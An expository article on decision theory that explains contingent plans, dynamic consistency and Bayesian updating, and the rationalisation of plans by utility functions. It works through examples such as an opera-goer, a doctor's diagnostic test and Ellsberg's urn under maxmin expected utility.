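# Conditional plans before and after learning: dynamic consistency and rationalisation by a utility function

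## Plans, beliefs and utility functions

A contingent plan lists what an agent would do after each thing it might learn. Economists, statisticians and philosophers study such plans because most choices involve both learning and acting. A doctor, for example, orders a test and then picks a treatment, and an investor waits for an earnings report and then sells or holds. In the standard Bayesian model, the agent starts with probabilities for the ways the world might be, revises them as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities.

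We can use the model to study a direct problem and an inverse one. In the direct problem, we know the agent's probabilities and utilities, work out the best plan in advance, and ask whether it will still be best after the evidence arrives. In the inverse problem, we have only the plan and some description of the agent's beliefs, and we try to find a utility function that would make the plan optimal, or show that none exists.

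### An evening out

Green and Park (1994), in *Bayes Contingent Plans*, describe someone who can go to the opera, go to a concert or stay at home. She knows the concert programme but not which of two operas is on, though she can find out from the newspaper. In this version, the operas are *Tosca*, which she loves, and *Wozzeck*, which she cannot bear. Green and Park give no numbers, so the ones here are only for illustration.

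The three things she can do are her *actions*. A *state* is a full description of everything uncertain that matters to her, and in this case there are two states, a *Tosca* night and a *Wozzeck* night. Her *utility function* puts a number u(a, w) on each action a in each state w:

| Action | *Tosca* night | *Wozzeck* night |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 10 | 0 |
| Concert | 5 | 5 |
| Home | 3 | 4 |

In the bottom row, an evening at home is worth 3 in one state and 4 in the other, even though the evening itself is the same whatever is playing across town. Perhaps on *Tosca* nights a friend goes without her and talks about it all the next day. Utility of this kind is *state-dependent*, meaning that it is assigned to each pair of action and state, and equal prizes need not be worth the same in every state.

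Savage (1972) made that assumption in *Foundations of Statistics*, which was first published in 1954 and is the starting point for most of this subject. He also saw the obvious objection to it. A person who buys a bathing suit rather than a tennis racket before a picnic would have done the opposite had she known that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replied that owning a bathing suit is an act, while consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket and nothing to do with it. He proposed that the ranking of these consequences is the same in every state. This works if someone can list all the consequences that matter, which state-dependent utility does not require.

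Her *prior* is her probability for each state before she has learned anything. Let it be 0.6 for *Tosca* and 0.4 for *Wozzeck*. The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility over the states, weighted by their probabilities:

U(a) = Σ P(w) u(a, w), summing over the states w.

The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 for the opera, 5 for the concert, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 for staying at home. If she had to decide now, she would go to the opera.

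### What learning changes

An *observation* is something the agent might learn, and an *evidential state* is what she has learned so far. Borhani and Green (2018), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, take evidential states as basic and order them by how specific they are. The least specific is the starting state, in which she has learned nothing. The opera-goer has three evidential states: she has read nothing, she has read that *Tosca* is on, or she has read that *Wozzeck* is on. Only one path leads to each state, so the structure is an *evidence tree*.

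Her *posterior* is her probability for a state w once she is in evidential state x. It follows from the prior by *Bayes' rule*:

P(w | x) = P(x | w) P(w) / P(x).

The rule applies only when P(x) is above zero, which Green and Park assume for every sequence of observations. If the newspaper is reliable and she reads *Tosca* in it, her probability for a *Tosca* night is 1 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

Less reliable evidence takes more care, as an example in *Identifying the occurrence or non occurrence of cognitive bias* (Borhani and Green, 2018) shows. A car has a broken fuel gauge that only ever shows "Full" or "Empty". The tank is nearly empty with probability 0.3, about half full with probability 0.4 and nearly full with probability 0.3. The gauge is right at the extremes, and with a half-full tank either reading is equally likely. It now shows "Empty". A half-full tank gives this reading half the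 time, so the reading has probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the probability that the tank is nearly empty is 0.3 / 0.5, or 3/5. Someone who merely ruled out a nearly full tank would get 0.3 / 0.7, or 3/7. This is wrong because it ignores part of what the driver has learned, which is that she got this reading and not the other. A full description of the state must include the reading as well as the fuel level, because she is uncertain about both before she looks at the gauge.

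Posterior expected utility has the same form as before, with the posterior in place of the prior:

U(a | x) = Σ P(w | x) u(a, w).

After reading *Tosca*, the opera-goer values the opera at 10, the concert at 5 and home at 3. After reading *Wozzeck*, she values them at 0, 5 and 4. So she would go to the opera after reading *Tosca* and to the concert after reading *Wozzeck*.

A *plan* assigns an action to every evidential state, including the starting one. Green and Park imagine the agent reporting what she would do if she had to act immediately, both before any observation and after each one. The opera-goer plans to choose the opera if she has read nothing, the opera if she reads that it is *Tosca*, and the concert if she reads that it is *Wozzeck*. Green and Park also assume that she learns nothing from when she has to choose. If people had to book early only for *Tosca*, having to book early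 would be evidence that the opera was *Tosca*, and the prior would be the wrong probabilities to use for her starting action.

A *strategy* is the part of a plan that assigns an action to each possible observation, judged as a whole before any observation is made. Her strategy has an expected utility in advance of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, higher than any of the other eight possible strategies. This is more than the 6 she expects from choosing the opera now, because the strategy lets her use the newspaper before she acts.

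### Two meanings of "consistency"

The word "consistency" covers two different demands in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* when the strategy it prefers beforehand agrees with the actions it prefers after each observation. The opera-goer is dynamically consistent because the strategy worth 8 has her at the opera on a *Tosca* night and at the concert on a *Wozzeck* night, and those are the evenings she wants once she has read the paper. Savage reduced this kind of case to a single choice made in advance. If a person will choose between acts f and g after finding out whether some event B has happened, Savage described them as choosing now among four composite acts: f either way, g either way, f if B and g otherwise, or g if B and f otherwise. He then showed that a best composite can have g in the B part exactly when the person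 does not prefer f to g given B.

The argument depends on ignoring what f and g would have yielded had B failed. Decision theorists use *consequentialism* here to mean that a choice made after an observation must ignore what would have happened under other observations. Someone violates this requirement if she turns down the concert on a *Wozzeck* night because of how she would have spent a *Tosca* night.

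*Immediate-dominance consistency*, which is Borhani and Green's term, concerns the action the agent would take now. In Green and Park's own telling, the opera-goer behaves oddly. She is inclined to go to the opera, but whichever opera she reads about in the newspaper, she will then be inclined to stay at home. The condition excludes this. Write ζ(x) for the action that the plan assigns to evidential state x:

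if ζ(x) = a for every x that can come immediately after z, then ζ(z) = a.

Green and Park call a plan "consistent" if it does not have the odd pattern at any point (their full definition also covers ties). Expected utility cannot produce the pattern without ties, because an action's value now is the average of its values after each possible headline. The condition rules nothing out when the later actions differ. The plan opera, opera, concert is consistent, and so is home, opera, concert.

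An agent can meet either demand and fail the other. If the odd opera-goer chooses a strategy in advance, she may well choose "home, whatever I read" and then stay at home as intended. She is then dynamically consistent, and the only thing that doesn't fit is her wish to go to the opera now. To show that she prefers two opposite things, we need the further premise that she values "home, whatever I read" exactly as much as "home". That premise fails if reading the news changes how she feels about the evening. Someone else might want to bind herself in advance to the concert on both nights, yet head for the opera on reading *Tosca*. She is dynamically inconsistent, but her plan, opera, opera, concert, passes the other test.

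### From a businessman to a record of choices

Both demands go back to a story of Savage's. A businessman is thinking of buying a property, and the next presidential election bears on how attractive it is. He would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was. So he buys without knowing who will win. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle* and left it informal. According to Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, he wanted to show that preferences among actions could serve as the foundation for Bayesian statistics. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, recount how he used the principle to motivate two formal postulates, P2 and P3. Under P2, the states where two acts agree make no difference to the preference between them. Under P3, learning that an event has happened never changes the ranking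 of sure prizes. State-dependent utility can satisfy P2 and violate P3, so one can keep much of the businessman's reasoning without the fixed ranking of prizes. Savage's theory also needs the agent's preferences between all pairs of acts, including acts that nobody would ever choose. Green and Osband (1989), in *A Revealed Preference Theory for Expected Utility*, needed only a fixed set of actions and a record of which one the agent picks as its probabilities change. Green and Park then replaced the probabilities in that record with the observations themselves, which leaves the plan as the only data.

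### The inverse question

Green and Osband's example is a doctor who bases each treatment on a medical history and an examination. If an accurate diagnosis becomes available afterwards, the frequencies of these diagnoses over many patients give a probability for each disease given each set of findings. The doctor's aims are much harder to determine. They may include the cure, the side effects, the cost to the patient, the doctor's own fee and the prestige of a difficult operation. But the treatments are on record, so we can ask whether there is a function u(a, w), of the treatment a and the patient's condition w, under which every recorded treatment was the best available.

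To *rationalise* a plan is to supply beliefs and a utility function under which its action maximises expected utility at every evidential state. Sometimes the beliefs come with the problem, as they do for the doctor, and sometimes they are part of what we have to find. In the weak version of the definition the planned action must do at least as well as any other:

U(ζ(x) | x) ≥ U(a | x) for every action a and every evidential state x.

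In the strict version it must do better than every other action, with > in place of ≥ whenever a differs from ζ(x).

The weak version rules out no plan. Suppose u(a, w) = 0 for every action in every state. All expected utilities are then 0, so every action is a best one and the inequality holds for any plan. With three actions and three evidential states, the opera-goer has 27 possible plans, and this function weakly rationalises all of them, including the odd one. Green and Osband point this out in a footnote. The function describes a person who, in Savage's phrase for a similar case, "simply doesn't care what happens to him", and Savage excluded such people by postulate.

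Banning constant functions would not help much. A function that assigns −1 to the concert in both states and 0 to the other two actions is not constant, but it still weakly rationalises going to the opera now and staying at home after either headline, since opera and home always tie. Every function that weakly rationalises these choices must have this tie. If home is at least as good as the opera after each headline, and the opera is at least as good as home beforehand, then the two must have the same utility in both states.

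So the definition has to deal with ties. Borhani and Green require the strict inequality at every evidential state. Green and Osband could not do this, because in their setting the probabilities vary continuously. If the probability of *Tosca* is p, the opera is worth 10p to our opera-goer and the concert 5, so at p = 0.5 they tie, and whichever she picks is only weakly best. Green and Osband therefore require each action the agent ever takes to be strictly best at some of the probabilities at which the agent takes it.

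Green and Park have the agent report every action that ties for best. A plan then assigns a set of actions to each evidential state, and the utility function must reproduce that set exactly:

a is in ζ(x) if and only if U(a | x) is the maximum.

With 7 non-empty sets of actions at each of three evidential states, there are 343 possible plans. The constant function now rationalises only one of them, the plan that lists all three actions at every state.

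Recording ties requires data that choices alone do not supply. Someone who picks the opera may prefer it or may be indifferent. Savage suggested attaching a tiny bonus to one option to see whether the choice changes, but pointed out that the tester would already have to know what counts as a bonus. He found it "especially objectionable" to ask the person to look inward. The strict version needs only one action per evidential state, but it leaves out any agent who is ever indifferent between her best options.

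## When the plan that is best beforehand is still best after learning

A doctor will get a test result before deciding whether to treat a patient. She can compare whole strategies now, or wait for the result and then compare treating with not treating. If she maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, both methods lead her to the same decision.

Suppose the patient is ill with probability 0.3. The test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if he is ill and 0.2 if he is well. The treatment has side effects, so it does some harm to a patient who doesn't need it:

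| Action | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 7 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 10 |

### Before and after the result

The patient is ill and tests positive with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. In the same way, he is ill and tests negative with probability 0.03, well and positive with probability 0.14, and well and negative with probability 0.56. Treating only on a positive result is therefore worth 0.27 × 10 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.14 × 7 + 0.56 × 10 = 9.28. The doctor has three other strategies, and all of them do worse:

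| Strategy | Expected utility beforehand |
|---|---|
| Treat only if positive | 9.28 |
| Always treat | 7.90 |
| Never treat | 7.00 |
| Treat only if negative | 5.62 |

Now suppose that she waits. A positive result has probability 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, so her posterior for illness after one is 0.27 / 0.41 = 27/41, or about 0.66. After a negative result it is 0.03 / 0.59 = 3/59, or about 0.05. If her probability of illness is p, treating is worth 10p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 3p and not treating is worth 10(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 3/13, or about 0.23, and treating is better when p is higher. She therefore treats after a positive result and does not treat after a negative one, which is the strategy worth 9.28.

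Without a test, she would treat, because the prior of 0.3 is above the threshold. Treating is worth 7.90, so the test adds 1.38.

### The proof

Let s be a strategy and s(x) the action it assigns to observation x. Its expected utility beforehand is

V(s) = Σ Σ P(w, x) u(s(x), w), summing over observations x and states w.

By Bayes' rule, P(w, x) = P(x) P(w | x) whenever P(x) is above zero. We can therefore collect the terms for each observation:

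V(s) = Σ P(x) U(s(x) | x), summing over observations with P(x) > 0.

Each term contains only one of the strategy's actions. In the example the terms are:

| Result | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.41 × 8.98 = 3.68 | 0.41 × 3.41 = 1.40 |
| Negative | 0.59 × 7.15 = 4.22 | 0.59 × 9.49 = 5.60 |

A strategy's total is the sum of one number from each row. The largest total comes from choosing the larger number in each row, 3.68 and 5.60.

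In general, a strategy is best beforehand exactly when its action is best after every observation of positive probability. Suppose some action a is better than s(x) after an observation x of positive probability. Switching to a after x and changing nothing else raises V(s) by P(x) [U(a | x) − U(s(x) | x)], which is positive, so s was not best beforehand. Conversely, if s assigns a best action to every observation of positive probability, each term P(x) U(s(x) | x) in V(s) is as large as it can be, and so is their sum.

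If evidence arrives in several stages, the agent can apply the argument to the last stage first and work back. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, points out that dynamic consistency makes this method, backward induction, a valid way to find the best strategy. The equivalence also gives an agent a reason to adopt Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, observe that someone choosing an update rule in advance would want a dynamically consistent one, because no other kind does better, judged by her preferences before learning.

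### What the proof assumes

The doctor must be free to combine any action after a positive result with any action after a negative one. If her hospital required the same action after both results, the best plan would be to treat everyone, and she would want to abandon it whenever a test came back negative.

She must also maximise expected utility, because otherwise V(s) need not split into separate terms. Siniscalchi gives an example with known probabilities. An urn holds balls numbered 1 to 100. If the ball drawn is any of 12 to 100, the agent receives $1 million whatever she does. If it is one of the first eleven, she can take $1 million for certain, or take a gamble that pays $5 million on balls 2 to 11 and nothing on ball 1. Her preferences are "rank-dependent", and she squares the probability of getting at least a given prize. Siniscalchi gives no utilities, so let them be 0 for nothing,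 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Planning to gamble is then worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, and planning to take the sure million is worth 1, so she plans to take the sure million. But once she learns that the ball is one of the first eleven, she prefers the gamble, which is now worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, against 1 for the sure million. A similar inconsistency arises for agents who cannot assign probabilities to the states.

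The doctor's tastes must stay the same, so that one utility function u appears in both calculations. A positive result may make her more afraid of side effects. If she foresaw this fear and counts it as a real harm, she can include it in u from the start, because the result is part of the state. The strategy may stop being best only if she judges it beforehand by one utility function and acts afterwards on another.

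She needs a correct list of what she might observe. Suppose that the laboratory telephones only when a test is positive. Not getting a call is then as informative as a negative result, and her probability should fall to 3/59. If she thinks she has learned nothing from the silence, she keeps her probability at 0.3 and treats. Her strategy then earns 7.90 instead of 9.28, even though she made no mistake with the observations on her list.

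When the result comes, she must also still remember what she knew before. Payoffs must depend only on the state and the action she takes, so they cannot include, for example, an insurance premium that depends on what she would have done after the other result.

The last requirement on this list is Bayes' rule itself, which does not cover observations of probability zero.

### Observations of probability zero

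Suppose the test strip turns blue, which the doctor had thought impossible. A complete strategy must include an instruction for a blue strip, but that instruction has no weight in V(s). Treating only on a positive result is worth 9.28 whether or not she would treat on blue, so both versions are best beforehand. Her posterior for illness given blue is 0 divided by 0. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, points out that any expected-utility agent is indifferent beforehand between plans that differ only after an event of probability zero, and that her beliefs after that event are undefined.

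A *conditional probability system* fills the second gap. It supplies a probability distribution P(· | E) for every event E that is not logically empty, including those of prior probability zero, and it links them by a single condition:

P(G | E) = P(G | F) P(F | E) whenever G is part of F and F is part of E.

If P(F | E) is above zero, this is Bayes' rule. If it is zero, both sides are zero, so the condition does not determine P(G | F). Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, prove that any such system amounts to an ordered list of priors. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the first prior on the list that gives the event positive probability.

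In their example, someone tosses a coin, and her first prior assigns probability 1/2 each to heads and tails. Her second prior, for a coin that has landed on its edge, assigns 7/8 to the normal part of the edge and 1/8 to a part that has worn thin. Her third, for a coin that has come to rest on one of two marked spots, assigns 1/2 to each spot. If she learns that the coin did not land on a face, she moves to the second prior. If she then learns that it isn't on the normal part of the edge either, she becomes certain that it is on the worn part. The third prior assigned this evidence a probability of 1, against 1/8 for the second, but she still uses the second because it comes earlier in the list.

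In Ortoleva's *hypothesis-testing* model, which Dominiak and colleagues use for comparison, she would instead weigh each prior by its plausibility to her and how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose the three priors have plausibilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. After the first surprise, she compares 1/3 with 1/6 and chooses the edge. After the second, she compares 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 with 1/6 and chooses the marked spots. This makes her dynamically inconsistent between the two surprises, even though the method seems statistically sensible. After learning that the coin is not on a face, she plans to bet on the worn edge if the normal edge is ruled out, but when it is ruled out, she bets on the marked spots.

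*Sequential rationality* requires an agent's action at every point to maximise expected utility given her beliefs there, even at points she never expected to reach. Game theorists need this because a player's beliefs after an unexpected move help determine whether anyone would make that move. In Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, her beliefs must also be the limit of Bayesian posteriors from priors that give everything a positive probability. We can give the blue strip a probability of 3ε if the patient is ill and ε if he is well, then let ε shrink to zero. The posterior for illness is 0.9ε / (0.9ε + 0.7ε), or about 0.56, for every ε, and the doctor should treat. If the probabilities are ε and 3ε instead, the posterior is 0.125 and she should not. Both limits are allowed, so she has to judge for herself whether an ill or a well patient is more likely to turn a strip blue, and act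 on that judgement.

Neither device removes her indifference beforehand, which Siniscalchi's 2026 paper addresses. Under his *structural preferences*, an agent strictly prefers one plan to another if, for every sequence of priors that approaches her conditional beliefs, the plan has higher expected utility once the priors get close enough. For example, a carmaker gives zero probability to battery and fuel-cell cars ever being viable. It does nothing if it must pay part of the research cost, but if a subsidy covers the whole cost, it strictly prefers to investigate, in case the technology works after all. The drawback is that some plans can no longer be ranked. In one version of the example, the two technologies would be equally profitable and the firm cannot say which is more likely to work, so it neither prefers one project to the other nor regards them as equally good in the usual sense.

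### How wrong a posterior can be

A doctor who updates by Bayes' rule will carry out her strategy after any observation that had positive probability. But carrying out one good strategy does not prove that she updated correctly.

Suppose that after a positive test she puts the probability of illness at 0.5 instead of 0.66. This is still well above 3/13, so she treats as planned. If she puts it at 0.2, treating is worth 7.6 and not treating is worth 8, so she abandons the plan. She then leaves the patient untreated after either result, which lowers the value of her strategy, calculated with her prior, from 9.28 to 7.00. She would have kept to the plan with any posterior above 3/13 after a positive result and any posterior below 3/13 after a negative one.

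To move from 0.3 to 0.2 after a positive result, she must treat evidence for the disease as evidence against it. A more common mistake is to stick too closely to the prior. Dominiak and colleagues describe a "conservative" rule whose posterior is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. After a positive test, this average is at least 0.3, so the doctor treats however much weight she gives the prior. After a negative test, it lies between 0.05 and 0.3. If the prior's weight is about 0.72 or more, the average reaches the treatment threshold, and she treats patients she had planned not to treat.

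If the doctor foresees that a positive result will wrongly leave her at 0.2, she knows that taking the test leads to no treatment, worth 7.00, while treating at once is worth 7.90. She would therefore turn down a free test. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, proves a general version of this for a wide class of preferences over monetary payoffs. An agent always welcomes more information if and only if her preferences meet this condition: whenever she prefers f to g after learning that E has happened, and the two pay the same when E fails, she also prefers f to g beforehand. The doctor breaks this condition because she prefers not treating after a positive result, but would not have committed herself to that beforehand.

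### A called-off bet

The doctor would make the same treatment decision with a posterior of 0.5 as with the correct one, but she might bet differently. Payoffs here are in units of utility, so attitudes to risk play no role. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the patient is ill, with the sale cancelled if the test is negative. Before the test, the offer is worth 0.27 × 1 − 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.024 to her, so she accepts. After a positive test, with a posterior of 0.5, the ticket is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so she wants to withdraw.

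We can construct such a bet for any departure from Bayes' rule after an observation x of positive probability. Let p be the Bayesian posterior for some event, q the agent's actual posterior, and r a price between them. If q is lower than p, she is willing to buy the ticket beforehand, when the deal is worth P(x)(p − r) > 0, but not afterwards, when it is worth q − r < 0. If q is higher than p, she is willing to sell the ticket beforehand but not afterwards. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) has an example in which three states have probabilities 12/20, 7/20 and 1/20, and the agent learns that the first is false. Bayes' rule gives the second state 0.875, but an agent who slightly under-reacts gives it 0.826. She would therefore plan to buy a ticket on the second state at 0.85, then refuse it after learning.

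A trader who knows the doctor's rule can also turn the disagreement into a certain loss for her. He sells her the ticket at 0.60 and adds a side bet that pays her 0.03 if the test is positive and costs her 0.02 if it is negative. By her prior, the side bet is worth 0.0005, so she takes it. If the test is positive, he offers to buy the ticket back for 0.55, and she accepts because she now values it at 0.5. She loses 0.60 − 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.02 overall. If the test is negative, the ticket sale is cancelled and she loses 0.02 on the side bet.

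This works only on someone who does not foresee the resale. *Non-Bayesian updating* models an agent who knows that she departs from Bayes' rule and allows for it in her plans. She could save money by refusing the whole package at the outset, but her preferences about the ticket would still differ before and after the test.

### The axioms

Dynamic consistency over all bets is thus far more demanding than success with one strategy. Decision theorists state it as an axiom about *acts*, which assign an outcome to every state. Write fEh for the act that yields whatever f yields if E happens and whatever h yields otherwise. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak and colleagues put the axiom this way, for every event E that matters to the agent beforehand and all acts f, g and h:

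fEh ≽ gEh if and only if f ≽_E g.

Here ≽ means "at least as good as" before learning, and ≽_E means the same after learning E. The called-off bet is one instance, where E is a positive test, f is the ticket at its price, and g and h are both no bet.

The first comparison has the act h on both sides, while the second doesn't involve h at all. So if the axiom holds, what h gives when E fails cannot affect the ranking. This is Savage's P2. Siniscalchi (2010) uses this to argue that we should expect people whose preferences violate P2 to violate dynamic consistency as well.

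Consequentialism requires that if f and g agree everywhere in E, the agent is indifferent between them once she has learned E. For events that matter beforehand, this follows from the axiom above, because fEh and gEh are the same act when f and g agree on E. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) credits Faro and Lefort with a result of this kind. Authors still list consequentialism separately because some weaken dynamic consistency and others want to cover events of probability zero.

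Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, kept all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, added dynamic consistency, and showed, without assuming expected utility at the start, that the agent must update by Bayes' rule. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms on preferences before and after learning, and formally proved links that others had taken for granted. According to the summary in *Conservative Updating* (2021), if the agent maximises expected utility at every evidential state, then dynamic consistency and consequentialism together are necessary and sufficient for Bayes' rule. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) divides Ghirardato's consistency condition into a forward half, which runs from the plan to its execution, and a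 backward half, which requires an agent who prefers f to g after learning E to be willing to commit beforehand to f if E happens and g if it does not.

Hanany and Klibanoff instead start from an agent who maximises expected utility beforehand. They require her to keep doing so after she learns something, with some new probability distribution for each event that matters beforehand, and call this property *closure*. Dynamic consistency then implies that the new distribution is the Bayesian one.

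### Updating by a loss function

Many statisticians now update in a way that looks Bayesian but does without a *likelihood*, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. They choose a loss function ℓ(θ; x), which scores how badly hypothesis θ fits data x, and compute

q(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) exp(−η ℓ(θ; x)).

Here π is the starting distribution, and the *learning rate* η determines how strongly the data count. This is *generalised Bayes*, which is useful when nobody trusts a full probability model of the data, but it raises the question of whether q is a belief.

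McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, answer that q is an ordinary Bayesian posterior if and only if, for some likelihood p,

ℓ(θ; x) = −(1/η) log p(x | θ) + c(x),

where c(x) may depend on the data but not on the hypothesis. Their example of a loss that fails is y²/(2σ²), for measurements y with an unknown spread σ. Whatever the measurement, unless it is exactly zero, this loss is lower for a larger σ, so the update always shifts weight towards larger values. A Bayesian cannot expect every possible observation to push her in the same direction. If she did, she should have moved already. The normal likelihood avoids this with an extra factor of 1/σ, which penalises large spreads.

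McAlinn and Takanashi also propose a quick check, which is to add up exp(−η ℓ) over all possible data and see whether the total is the same for every hypothesis. This is too strict as a necessary condition, because it ignores their own term c(x). If we halve both likelihoods for a negative result in the medical test, from 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.05 and 0.4, the posteriors do not change, since the factor of one half cancels. But the totals become 0.95 for illness and 0.60 for health, so the update fails the check even though it is exactly Bayesian.

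When q is not a belief, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret it as a *decision posterior*, a rule for choosing at random among actions. An agent who applied expected utility to such rules would have no need to randomise, since she could take the best action. To justify a spread-out q, she needs a further preference for staying close to π, and under their assumptions this preference leads back to the formula above. The formula is coherent in the sense that processing two batches of data one after the other gives the same q as processing them together, but they stress that this is a different requirement from dynamic consistency.

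The medical test shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the doctor uses the correct likelihoods but sets η to one half, so that she gives the evidence half its usual weight. Her posterior for illness is then about 0.48 after a positive test and 0.13 after a negative one, and she can process any number of tests in any order without contradicting herself. A perfect Bayesian would reach the same posteriors if the test were positive with probability 0.78 for an ill patient and 0.37 for a well one, but those are not the probabilities she held beforehand. Because her posterior is above 3/13 after a positive test and below it after a negative one, she follows her treatment strategy exactly, but she still backs out of the ticket at 0.6.

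## Plans when the probabilities are unknown

An agent who cannot settle on one probability for each state may hold a *set of priors* instead, containing every distribution she takes seriously. She then has several expected utilities for each act and needs a way to turn them into one ranking. Under *maxmin expected utility*, for which Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, she judges each act by the prior that is worst for it:

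V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taking the minimum over all priors P in her set.

An agent of this kind tends to avoid bets with unknown probabilities. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. She can also make a plan and then abandon it after learning something the plan already covered.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody has told the agent. She draws one ball, and a bet is worth 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. Write b for the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3:

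| Bet | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maxmin agent prefers red to black but also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Ellsberg reported that people typically choose this way. No single prior fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, so the choices violate Savage's P2.

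Now suppose that she will hear whether the ball is yellow before she picks a colour. If it is yellow, she receives 1; otherwise, she bets on red or black. Planning to bet on black amounts to holding "black or yellow", which guarantees 2/3, while planning to bet on red amounts to holding "red or yellow", which guarantees only 1/3. She therefore plans to bet on black.

The ball turns out not to be yellow. Under *prior-by-prior updating*, she applies Bayes' rule to every prior in her set:

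P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b).

This ranges from 1/3, if the urn has no yellow balls, to 1, if it has no black ones. A bet on red is now worth at least 1/3 and a bet on black may be worth 0, so she bets on red.

### Where the proof fails

With a single prior, the value of a strategy is a sum with one term for each observation, and the agent can maximise each term separately. With several priors, she takes a minimum over the whole sum:

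V(s) = min Σ P(x) U_P(s(x) | x), with one prior P for all the terms.

The prior that is worst for the whole strategy need not be the worst one after each observation. Here is the plan to bet on black under the two extreme priors:

| Prior | Earned if yellow | Earned if not yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| No yellow balls | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If there are no black balls, then there are 60 yellow ones, and her gain on yellow makes up for her loss on black. Once she is told that the ball is not yellow, yellow can no longer make up for that loss, but she still judges black by the prior under which there are no black balls.

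This can happen even if she knows exactly how likely each observation is. Galanis gives an example with four states and two priors, together with their mixtures. The first prior gives the states probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. She will learn whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and every prior gives each of these a probability of 1/2. The acts f = (1, 2, −2, 3) and g = (1, 2, 1, −1) differ only in the last two states. Beforehand, f is worth 0.85 and g 0.6. After she learns that the state is one of the last two, both are worth 0, so even a slight increase in g's payoffs would make her switch to g. The prior that gives f its lowest value changes from the first to the second after this observation.

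If she is a consequentialist, updating differently would not let her follow through on both of Ellsberg's choices. Suppose that yellow pays 0 instead of 1. She then plans to bet on red. But after learning "not yellow" she faces the same choice as before, because yellow's payoff no longer matters. Consequentialism requires her to choose the same colour in both versions, while dynamic consistency requires black when yellow pays 1 and red when it pays 0. As Hanany and Klibanoff point out, an update rule that ignores both the plan and the options she started with must conflict with one of the two choices.

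She could avoid dynamic inconsistency by ranking one act above another only when it is better under every prior. According to *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, prior-by-prior updating is dynamically consistent for this unanimity rule. But the rule does not rank betting on black against betting on red, before or after the announcement, even though she has to choose a bet.

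### Fitting the priors to the order of learning

One response keeps consequentialism and dynamic consistency and restricts the set of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, prove that an agent who follows maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if her set is *rectangular* and she updates it prior by prior. To test a set for rectangularity, take the probabilities of the next observations from one prior and the posterior after each observation from any other. Every prior that can be put together in this way must already belong to the set. The agent can then find the worst case in pieces:

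V(s) = min Σ μ(x) [min U_P(s(x) | x)].

The inner minimum is over posteriors after x, and the outer minimum is over the probabilities μ of the observations. Improving the action after one observation can no longer lower the total, so she can again choose her plan one observation at a time.

Some problems have this form from the start. If the agent were going to hear whether the ball is red, Ellsberg's set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is 1/3 under every prior, however the other balls divide between black and yellow. The set is not rectangular when the agent will hear whether the ball is yellow, because the number of red balls is fixed and a prior with few yellow balls must therefore have many black ones.

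*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* shows the effect of adding the missing combinations. Combining "no yellow balls" from one prior with "no black balls among the rest" from another gives a prior on which all 90 balls are red. At the other extreme, the probability of red is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which corresponds to 10 red balls. An agent who knows that there are 30 red balls must therefore act as if there could be anywhere from 10 to 90. "Black or yellow" is now worth 0 beforehand and "red or yellow" is still worth 1/3, so she plans to bet on red and does so. She would even rather bet on the 30 red balls than on the other 60, since the bet on red is worth 1/9 and the bet on the others is worth 0.

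The paper accepts this reversal as reflecting the ambiguity that the announcement adds. It also quotes a contrary view from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons unaffected by ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider concede that their axiom may be limiting, but reply that without it one must also explain how the agent settles the conflict between her earlier and later preferences.

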